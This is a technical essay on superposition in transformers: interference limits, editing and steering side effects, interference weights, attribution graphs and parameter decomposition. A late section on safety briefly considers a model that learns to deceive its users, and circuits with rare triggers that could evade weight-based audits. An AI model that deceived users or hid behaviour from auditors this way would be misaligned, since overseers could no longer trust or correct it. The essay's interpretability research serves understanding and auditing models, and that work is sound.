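Overlap between tokens was unavoidable here, and random directions would also give a 1/D trend. The loss result is more informative, but wider models in these families tend to be deeper too, so interference may not explain all of it. Neither measurement shows how features overlap in the middle of the network, where nobody has a complete list of them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite earlier work that used sparse autoencoders to find about 12 million interpretable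 features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers who found them thought the full set was probably orders of magnitude larger. If the model really uses even a small fraction of these, it uses far more features than it has dimensions. But Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, think it is unclear how strongly the success of such methods supports superposition.

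Superposition also appears to improve performance. Liu and colleagues got lower losses from toy models with more superposition at the same width, and they suggest encouraging it in language models. Developers who want efficient models may therefore have little reason to prefer separate features.

### Separation within a noise budget

Because the directions can't all be at right angles, superposition rules out a private region for every feature. But a reader may not need perfect isolation. Suppose it can tolerate an error of τ, and must still work when the interference is c times its typical size. Then c√(k/D) can be at most τ, which gives

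k ≤ D(τ/c)²

For τ = 0.5 and c = 4, a stream with 768 dimensions can have 12 other active features, and one with 4,096 can have 64. Below this limit, features are separate for practical purposes, even though almost no two are at right angles.

This is a weaker guarantee than encapsulation gives in software, because all readers share the noise budget. A component that adds ten more active features to the stream reduces every reader's margin, including that of readers that don't use those features. Showing that a reader is safe therefore requires knowing its direction and also how many features, and which ones, can be active together. The same overlaps also produce interference weights, which are virtual weights that connect features but are useless or harmful to the model.

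### Computing with overlapping features

Components also have to compute new features from the stored ones, which is harder than storing them. Hänni and colleagues studied a network that receives m yes-or-no features and must work out, for every pair, whether both are present. The obvious design has one neuron per pair, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). This is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this design needs 499,500 neurons.

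The design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so the neuron activates when at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether both features in a pair are present, a later component averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Other active features cause errors in some of these neurons, but the errors mostly average out if few features are active. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of neurons needed grows no faster than m to the power 2/3, where m is the number of features, even when the inputs are also in superposition.

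Each layer's errors become input noise for the next, and in a simple stack of such layers they can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by inserting an error-correcting layer after each computing layer, which doubles the depth. Their proofs assume that features are yes-or-no and that only a few are active at once.

Such computation also has an upper limit. Adler and Shavit point out that a network's parameters must contain enough bits to specify which functions it computes. So for a broad class of tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although they can store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also give a design that comes close to this limit and makes no errors. It assumes a constant number of active features, and allowing v of them multiplies the required network size by a factor that includes v · 2^v, which is 10,240 for ten active features.

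In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea to whole modules by describing how to run many small networks inside one large one. Each small network uses its own random subspace of a shared residual stream. The subspaces overlap, so each small network picks up some noise from the others. It may also share neurons with them, so each of its neurons has several copies that it can average. To hold T small networks of n parameters each, with at most k active at once, the large network needs about kTn parameters, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

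Some of the original math was wrong, because errors in that design grow too quickly from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrects it with a new design, which omits the residual stream for simplicity. The main problem is that active circuits leak into inactive ones, which send the leak back as noise in the next layer. Suppose there are T circuits, each m neurons wide, in a network D neurons wide. With no noise suppression, the error is multiplied by about √(Tm/D) at each layer. If the circuits have four times as many neurons in total as the network, the error doubles at each layer and is about 1,000 times as large after ten layers.

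The new design requires inactive circuits to ignore small inputs, which a ReLU can do because it is flat below zero. With z active circuits, the error in an active circuit at layer l, from the second layer on, is then on the order of

√((l − 1) z T m²/D²)

This only triples between layers 2 and 10. Keeping it small limits T to roughly D²/(z m²).

In practice the limit may be much lower. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a test with hand-written weights in which each circuit is four neurons wide and rotates a two-dimensional vector. For a network 1,000 neurons wide with one active circuit, the formula allows about 62,500 circuits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting in even about 500 was hard, though that is only twice as many as the network could hold without sharing neurons. Once noise switched on circuits that should have been inactive, the errors quickly grew out of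 control.

One of the researchers behind this test reports that models like GPT-2 small rarely have more independent pieces of computation than neurons in a layer, though these results are very early. He doubts that any real model comes close to the theoretical limit. If he is right, computation in language models may be much less crowded than storage, and there would be fewer parts to check.

It isn't clear how often training finds designs like these. Adler and Shavit mention later work in which small trained networks developed one of their techniques. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the published designs generally rely on sparse weights (most are at or near zero), whereas its own toy model of the pairwise task has dense circuits. The circuits may be dense because a single computing layer has no noise from earlier layers to suppress. In preliminary experiments for *Circuits in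 Superposition 2*, one-layer networks developed sparse connections only when noise was added to their inputs. Another toy model may not compute in superposition, as the title of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) indicates. In GPT-2 small, slight changes to activations often have little effect on the output, which Hänni and colleagues regard as weak evidence of error correction.

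### Side effects of edits and steering

Knowledge editing, which changes a single fact by adjusting a few of a model's weights, is a practical test of separation. If facts were perfectly encapsulated, editing one would leave the others unchanged. Popular methods such as ROME and MEMIT work for single edits, but the model deteriorates badly after dozens or hundreds of edits. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao et al., 2024) attributes this to overlap between the representations of different facts.

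These methods treat the output matrix W of an MLP layer as a lookup table. The neurons' activations for a subject, such as a person's name, form a key k, and the layer adds the value Wk to the stream. An edit changes the value for one key, k_e, by a vector δ. The value for any other key k_j then changes by p δ, where

p = (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_j)/(k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e)

and C is KKᵀ for a matrix K whose columns are the model's keys. This is a rescaled overlap between the two keys. If p is 0, the other fact doesn't change, and if p is 1 it changes as much as the edited one. The changes from successive edits add up. For example, if p is typically 0.05 in size and the changes are independent, 100 similar edits will shift an unrelated value by about half as much as one direct edit.

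Hu and colleagues calculated p for all pairs among 128 subjects in 11 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1, and found overlap in every layer. Most values were close to zero, especially in larger models, but a few were very large. In the first layer of GPT-J, p is 1.00 for the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Editing that layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language also makes the model give French as Bukovsky's. Superposition may not fully explain this. The two names are spelled alike, and little other information is available at the first layer, so its input may be nearly the same for both.

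Steering is a different intervention, which adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs and doesn't change the weights. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured its side effects in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They calculated steering directions for behaviors such as conciseness by comparing prompts that encourage a behavior with prompts that discourage it. They then steered each model at five strengths and had another model score the text from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviors.

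Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs had a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Models therefore seem to tolerate random disturbances well, as expected from the noise budget, but not disturbances along directions they use.

Overlap between the steering directions explains little of the variation in their side effects. Cosine similarity, which measures this overlap, accounted for at most 19 percent of the variation, and the best alternative measure accounted for 23 percent. Steering along a direction that overlapped little with the refusal direction could still affect refusals. Overlap is also symmetric, while the effects often weren't. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.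 When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs 18 to 26 percent of the time. Most of the side effects must therefore depend on how later components process the change.

Some of these effects aren't leakage, because a model that explains more will be less concise however well its features are separated. A single pattern, mostly a trade-off between elaboration and brevity, accounted for about 64 percent of the variance. But when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, about half of the significant effects hardly changed.

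Better interventions can reduce the damage. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) criticizes many existing methods for implicitly assuming that all directions are equally harmful to disturb. It proposes COAST, which uses activation statistics similar to C in the editing formula to estimate how harmful it is to disturb each direction. The paper reports that COAST does less harm to unrelated abilities for a given change in behavior.

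### Features that are not independent directions

The interference formula assumes that every feature is a single direction and that features are unrelated. Some information needs several dimensions, but that changes little. In the analysis by Bushnaq and Mendel, the noise from another active subspace with m dimensions is about √(m/D) instead of √(1/D). Fifty active two-dimensional features in a 768-dimensional stream would cause a typical error of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for one-dimensional features. Encapsulation must then protect the whole subspace, which researchers can search for by training a rotation of the stream.

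Curved features are a more serious objection. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Monday and Tuesday then have an overlap of 0.62, which would count as severe interference under the formula if each day were a separate feature. But a component that reads both of the circle's dimensions can still tell the days apart, and the overlap is useful because it reflects that the two days are adjacent. Counting every point on a curve as a feature would exaggerate both the number of features and the harm from their overlap. Curves also make editing harder, since adding a fixed vector can move the stream's value off the circle to a point that never occurred in training. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks can represent features nonlinearly, but expect this to be inefficient in general.

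Interference can be smaller or larger than the formula suggests when features are correlated. The estimate √(k/D) assumes that the contributions have random signs and partly cancel. If 50 active features all had an overlap of +0.036 with the one being read, the error would be 1.8, about seven times the usual 0.26. The toy models mostly avoided this by placing features that occur together at right angles to each other. When there was no room for that, the models placed these features side by side, which does less harm than it would for unrelated features because the neighboring feature is usually present too. With even less room, a network merged two such features into one direction representing their sum.

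Language models may also share computation between related facts. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that all lookups that return "Paris" could use the same neurons, whether the question is about the location of the Eiffel Tower or the capital of France. These lookups would then be parts of one circuit, and sharing neurons would be efficient.

Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. A feature that is active on almost every input constantly takes up part of the noise the model can tolerate, unless its direction overlaps very little with those of other features.

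These objections mean that overlap alone is a poor measure of how badly a model lacks encapsulation. Overlap between related features can be useful, and overlap between features that never occur together does little harm. But even useful overlap is a problem for someone who wants to change one feature without affecting the rest. For example, it may help a model to store two Russian writers in nearly the same way, but editing the native language of one could then change the other's too.

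## Connections between features that no circuit uses

Even if researchers found every feature in a transformer, they would still need to know which features affect which others, and the weights are the natural place to look. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's parameters to a program's compiled binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and its activations to the program's memory. A weight means little to someone who doesn't understand the activations it connects, just as an instruction like `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for.

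Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, concludes that finding meaningful variables matters more than finding modules. A program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but he finds the idea of a program whose memory doesn't divide into coherent variables "terrifying". He thinks researchers need interpretable features to understand a network at all, though modularity may make it easier. Such features would also provide the "ultimate kind of modularity", because researchers could consider each parameter by itself, as a connection between two features.

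This would let someone check a network one weight at a time. But superposition makes this hard, even for a researcher who has found exactly the right features.

### Weights in superposition

Features have virtual weights between them, just as neurons do, and training can't set these weights independently either. With F features on each side and D dimensions between them, the F² weights depend on only 2FD numbers. When F is much larger than D, many unrelated features are connected by interference weights, which arise only because the features' directions overlap.

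Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrate this in the same kind of network as *Toy Models of Superposition*, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They examine U = WᵀW, the product of the matrices that compress and restore the features, rather than the individual feature directions. Its entry U_ij is the virtual weight from input feature j to output feature i. The network only has to copy each feature to the output, so the ideal U would have 100 ones on its diagonal and 9,900 zeros elsewhere. U cannot equal this matrix, which has rank 100, because U has rank at most 20. If all 100 directions have length one, the classic bound on overlap puts the typical size of the 9,900 off-diagonal weights at 0.20 or more.

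Interference in weights has two main definitions. Under the first, interference is any difference from the ideal weights, which the network would have if nothing forced its features to share dimensions. Under the second, a weight is real if ablating it raises the loss, and interference if the loss stays the same or falls. The two definitions can give different results for the same weight. If a diagonal weight is 0.9 instead of its ideal value of 1, the first definition gives −0.1 of interference, but ablation would show that the weight as a whole is real.

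Olah and colleagues also trained a second network with a different random seed and compared each weight with its counterpart in the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. When the networks were trained for longer, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still didn't. So the interference weights reflect how a particular network packed its features, not what the task requires. Anthropic researchers had previously seen a similar pattern when they compared features in two small language models.

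In language models, interference weights overlap in size with the weights that circuits use, so researchers can't separate them by ignoring everything below some threshold. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, whose task was to imitate a circuit with random weights instead of copying its input. Ablating each weight would tell the two kinds apart, but this is impractical in a large model, because with 10 million features there would be 10¹⁴ weights to test.

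Another approach, which takes less compute, is to train a ranking of the weights by importance. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) does this for a toy model based on the same note. Removing the lowest-ranked weights reduced the loss below the intact model's, as one would expect if some of the weights were harmful.

### Interference weights in a trained transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization, so multiplying its matrices gives exact virtual weights.

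A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues described the MLP using a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing a single activation. Each transcoder feature reads along one direction and writes along another, as a neuron does. But there are usually more features than neurons, and few are active at once, so each is more likely to have a single meaning. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already used transcoders and sparse autoencoders to turn the computation in MLPs and in attention heads' value and output matrices into a strictly linear graph.

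With 4,096 transcoder features, 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 positions, the model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times its number of parameters. Some connect a token directly to a logit, and others pass through attention or end at a transcoder feature. About 105 million of them determine how strongly one token or position attends to another.

One of Turner and colleagues' examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts a final "E". The logits are the sum of contributions from three paths. The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

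The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. This weight is an accident of the shared 256 dimensions, but a researcher who read only the weights would take it for the model's strongest prediction of what comes after "IN".

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues use two measures to identify such weights. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. For a weight w that leads to a token's logit, it is the average over the data of

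½ s² w² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. A weight of 2 toward a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores only 0.0002 nats when s is 1. A weight half as large toward a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, over 500 times as much. So a weight can be large and ineffective if other paths reliably keep its target improbable.

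Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is ablated. For a weight that leads to a logit, the increase at one position is

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw

where the last term, sw, applies only if the target is the correct next token. For "IN" and "utions" it never applies. What remains is negative for any positive weight, so the weight makes the prediction worse every time it has an effect. Its effectiveness is also about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted these weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were plausible upper-case endings too.

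A feature's largest weights sometimes make sense. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights connect it to Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, and its largest weights connect it to Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

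In a third case, large weights cancel. One feature is active on line breaks in blocks of computer code, yet its largest positive direct inputs carry information about position in the text. It also receives position information through attention, and the two inputs almost exactly offset each other. The feature depends instead on signs of nearby code, which it receives through attention. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from responding to them. Someone who followed its largest weights would wrongly conclude that it tracks position.

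Across the whole model, the most effective weights are nearly all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights are a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective weights barely matter. This makes sense because training puts strong pressure on the model to correct harmful weights with large effects and almost none to correct those with tiny effects.

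### How much remains after pruning

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text the model had not seen in training. The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats.

| Share of weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first hurt performance far more. Even with the better ordering, performance was much worse once only 1 percent of the weights remained, about the number of parameters in the original model.

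A more precise measure probably wouldn't help much, because a large share of the weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent lowered the loss on average. Even after excluding weights with statistically uncertain effects, tens of percent remained, which means a one-layer model has tens of millions of helpful weights.

Most of the benefit is concentrated in a small fraction of the weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 percent of the weights (about 8 million) account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6 percent (about 45 million) account for 99 percent. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many together could have a different effect.

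Connections that no circuit uses make a transformer's weights less useful as a dependency graph, which programmers consult to see what a change might affect. The virtual weights give a complete list of what could directly read a feature, but the list includes almost everything. Many of the listed connections are unused, and the size of their weights doesn't show which ones. Finding out which connections matter requires running the model on data, and the answer applies only to that kind of data.

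### Tracing one prompt at a time

Anthropic researchers developed attribution graphs largely to avoid interference weights. Each graph describes the computation on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
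2. They run the original model on the prompt and hold its attention weights and normalization factors at their values from that run. They also add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the final logits match exactly.
3. The input to each feature is now a weighted sum of what came before. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value a_s w_st, where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the virtual weight between them.
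4. They remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behavior explained by 20 percent.

Most interference weights disappear in the third step, because a_s is zero for every inactive feature. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. The remaining graph can be quite readable. For example, an 18-layer research model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its graph has three main paths, which lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the answer.

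The graphs describe a stand-in for the model that may not work the way the model does. Without the corrections in the second step, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graphs had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When the researchers disturbed the stand-in and the original in the same way, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The graphs also don't show why an attention head attends where it does.

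An attribution graph resembles a trace of one run of a program. The trace lists which functions called each other in that run, but a programmer couldn't use it to prove that a function has no other callers. Similarly, an attribution graph can explain a behavior without showing that the parts involved are isolated from the rest of the model.

Restricting the analysis to one subject instead of one prompt can cover more connections. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 two-number addition problems and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. Features for the numbers being added connected to features for combinations such as "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9", which promoted answers ending in 5. These global weights were readable only because the researchers had left out everything that isn't involved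 in addition.

### Filtering by use and changing the basis

A similar idea works for the whole model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that are never active together across millions of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly its two features are active together, which reduces the weights between unrelated features. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) supports this approach. It defines the effective interference between two features as the product of their overlap, how often they are active together, and how strongly they are active at those times.

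However, this filter doesn't separate helpful connections from harmful ones among those that get used. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange correlated features so that their overlap reinforces the correct reading. The filter would treat such a connection the same as one that adds noise. Effectiveness has the same limitation, and Turner and colleagues found that its results are quite similar to those of measures based on joint activity.

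They think it is more promising to look for a better basis, meaning a different choice of units to connect. Suppose that 1,000 tokens tend to end words, and that any of 1,000 others can start the next word. Connecting these tokens directly takes a million weights, all of them helpful. Connecting them through a single unit for "a word has just ended" takes 2,000. The model may look dense only because individual tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for it. Nobody has found such a basis for the tiny model yet, but effectiveness and helpfulness would make it easy to recognize, because researchers could then discard nearly all the weights.

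### Decomposing parameters instead of activations

Researchers using transcoders divide activations into parts and then look for connections between them. Another approach is to divide up the parameters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that individual neurons and attention heads are unsuitable as the parts because they often have several unrelated roles, and because some representations seem to span multiple layers.

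Attribution-based parameter decomposition treats all of a model's parameters as one long vector and splits it into a sum of component vectors. Training encourages the components to add up to the original, to be as simple as possible, and to be needed only rarely, so that a few of them are enough for any one input. But each component takes up as much memory as the whole model. Stochastic parameter decomposition reduces the cost by splitting each weight matrix W into simpler pieces:

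W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads along v_c and writes along u_c. There can be more subcomponents than dimensions, so the method can separate circuits in superposition. A second network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g at each token, from 0 for unnecessary to 1 for essential. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and training penalizes any change in the model's output. The output should therefore be the same whether a subcomponent with g = 0 is on, off or somewhere in between.

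This is close to a test of encapsulation, since it requires that no change to the unused parts disturbs the parts in use. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the test stricter by searching for the most damaging multipliers instead of using random ones. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, their method found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token.

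The decomposition is far from perfect. With random multipliers, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 nats, a level the original model reached after about 27 percent of its training. The method reproduced the model better than transcoders trained in the usual way with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective, although the transcoders then did worse on objectives they had not been trained on. Allowing up to eight times as many subcomponents barely changed the number the method used, whereas the number of transcoder features grew with the space available. This suggests that the subcomponents reflect something about the model and not just the method's settings.

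Some subcomponents span several attention heads. Several heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens, and the same subcomponent of the layer's query matrix is largely responsible in each. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated it, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. If the model has modules, they may therefore not be the attention heads that researchers usually study.

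In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895 when all the others are off. Four carry the information that a princess is female, and two indicate that a word like "her" may follow the verb. These six do not form a self-contained circuit, because also turning on the most damaging combination of the supposedly irrelevant subcomponents lowers the probability of "her" to below 0.0005.

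A search that allowed for such interference kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the worst combination lowered the probability to 0.443. The six can produce the answer on their own, but the rest of the model can still interfere with it. Researchers often find circuits by switching everything else off, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many of the results have the same flaw.

It isn't clear how strict the test should be. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some value. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.3. But an adversarial search that removes only the negative ones raises the error to about 5, even though the model doesn't use any of these circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't want complete robustness. They limit the search by making it use the same multipliers for many texts, so it can't exploit the noise in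 any one text. Even so, their decomposition broke down completely after 160 steps of searching, and they think a better one is possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing the write direction of one subcomponent that is active at the start of text emoticons so that the model would complete them all as surprised faces. This worked, with some side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more elsewhere, and fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer in both places. They admit that they chose an unusually easy case, in which a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons.

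Parameter decomposition assumes that a model's parameters are a sum of separate mechanisms, which Olah and colleagues doubt is always true. For example, a network that must double two features sharing one dimension as opposite directions needs only a single weight of 2. If each feature had its own mechanism, the weights would add up to 4. Decomposition could treat the weight as one shared mechanism, but Olah and colleagues find that less natural when features share only part of a weight. Turner and colleagues expect interference to remain in the virtual weights between parameter components, because the components still communicate through the residual stream.

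### Whether safety work can ignore interference weights

Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can quite likely ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than real ones. Interference weights don't help the model, so they are essentially noise. If a model learned to deceive its users because doing so improved its performance in training, the circuits responsible should consist of weights that lower the loss. But they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. They suggest that the answer may determine whether researchers can analyze a whole model rather than one prompt at a time.

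The main reason for doubt is that people can choose inputs that exploit the noise. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to classify inputs using fewer dimensions than there were classes. They calculated which small change to an input would best cause a wrong answer. This change alters each part of the input in proportion to how much that part's direction overlaps with the difference between the directions for the correct and wrong classes. It alters even parts that provide evidence only for unrelated classes. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. As networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5 to 98 percent.

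Image classifiers showed the predicted pattern as well. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though other things can too. They did not test language models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on images. Features that rarely occur together in ordinary data normally cause little interference, but an attacker can activate them together on purpose.

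Filtering could also remove connections that matter. The tiny model's 331 million virtual weights together improve its predictions by 4.94 nats per token over random guessing, an average of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats per weight. A weight that improved the prediction of one token in a billion by a full nat would have a helpfulness of only 10⁻⁹. Its average effect would look like noise even if the weight were part of a circuit that responds to a rare trigger. Safety researchers might care about such a circuit, so a low average score does not show that a connection is safe to ignore.

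## Low-dimensional channels between components

Virtual weights connect almost all components, but two attention heads may communicate mainly through a channel, which is a subspace of a few dimensions that one head writes to and the other reads from.

### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to look for channels in the weights. If an earlier component writes through a matrix W and a later one reads through a matrix R, their composition score is

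C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between the first one's write vector and the second one's read vector. For two heads, W is the writer's W_OV, and R depends on how the output enters the reader. It is the reader's W_OV for value composition, W_QK for key composition and the transpose of W_QK for query composition.

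Suppose a stream has four dimensions. One head writes equally to the first and second dimensions, and another reads equally from the second and third. Then ‖W‖ and ‖R‖ are both √2, ‖RW‖ is 1, and the score is 0.5. If the second head instead read from the first and second dimensions, the score would be 0.71, and if it read from the third and fourth, the score would be 0.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proves that if one side's directions are random, the average of C² is exactly 1/d in a stream with d dimensions, the same as for the squared overlap of two random vectors. A score of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance in a stream with four dimensions. In GPT-2 small, which has 768, the chance level is about 0.036.

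The score can easily miss a narrow channel because it averages over all the directions that two heads use. Suppose each head uses 64 directions with equal weight, and the heads match perfectly in one direction but are unrelated in the others. The match raises the score from 0.036 to only about 0.039. Scoring only the part of the writing head that uses the shared direction gives 0.125.

### Induction heads and the indirect-object task

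Researchers have mostly looked for channels in two circuits whose heads they already knew.

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "Ada", an induction head attends to "Lovelace" and copies it to the output. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about each token to the stream at the next position, so the stream at "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came just before. The induction head uses this information to form a key at "Lovelace" that matches its query at the second "Ada", which is an example of key composition.

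The second circuit performs indirect-object identification, which lets the model answer "Mary" in the earlier sentence about Mary and John. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023) traced this behavior by hand to about two dozen heads in GPT-2 small. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads receive this information through value composition and write a signal at the last position. Mover heads, which copy names to the output, receive that signal through query composition and attend less to "John".

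### Signals with one to three dimensions

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, gave the first detailed account of such channels in a language model. They began with the ordinary composition score, but pairs of heads that were known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They then applied the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a head's matrix as a sum of 64 slices:

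W_OV = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Slice k reads along v_k and writes along u_k with strength σ_k. The read directions of different slices are perpendicular, and so are their write directions.

Scoring each slice separately gave much clearer results. In inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 of layer 8, counting both from zero), one slice's score with mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for that head's slices. The other inhibition heads each had one dominant slice too, and duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two slices.

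Merullo and colleagues measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", which is normally about 0.7. Deleting the dominant slice from one inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14 percent, although deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the dominant slice in each inhibition head, the difference was 0.3. It was only 0.04 when they instead kept only the slice with the largest σ, so the channel isn't simply whatever a head writes most strongly.

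The researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of one fixed vector. Negative multiples made the mover head avoid the first name and positive ones made it avoid the second, regardless of what the names were. The channel therefore carries a position in the sentence, like a function argument that can be 1 or 2. Patching the inhibition channel between similar sentences removed 97.5 percent of the difference between the two names' logits and changed the answer in 35 percent of cases. A direction trained for this purpose did only somewhat better, at 111.5 and 45.1 percent.

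Longer lists need more dimensions. In another task, the prompt names several objects and then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing object. Merullo and colleagues took three slices from heads 7.9 and 8.6 and set the slices' outputs to different points in the three-dimensional space they span. Each place in the list had its own region of that space, and choosing a point in a region moved the mover head's attention to the corresponding object. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. Setting the outputs to a point in the correct region raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 percent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four.

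This is a good candidate for an interface, because it has few dimensions and a meaning that carries over between tasks. The inhibition heads also attend to earlier items in ordinary lists such as "serotonin, dopamine, and". However, the original circuit doesn't include every head that writes where the mover head reads. Merullo and colleagues found four others with slices that compose strongly with the mover head. One of them, head 8.3, attends to plausible continuations. For example, it attends from "eating" to "pork" but much less from "drinking" to "pork". Adding its signal to the stream changed the mover head's attention inconsistently, and the head's exact role is unclear.

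The method also failed for key composition, where no slice stood out in the connection from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5. This may be because the signal isn't low-dimensional. One dimension is enough for a pointer to the first or second name, but an induction head has to recognize any token in the vocabulary, which probably takes many more.

### Signals that vary with the prompt

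A slice that matters on one prompt may do nothing on another, and composition scores can't show this because they depend only on the weights. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, therefore applied the decomposition to attention scores as the model runs. With W_QK in slices, the score between positions i and j is

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

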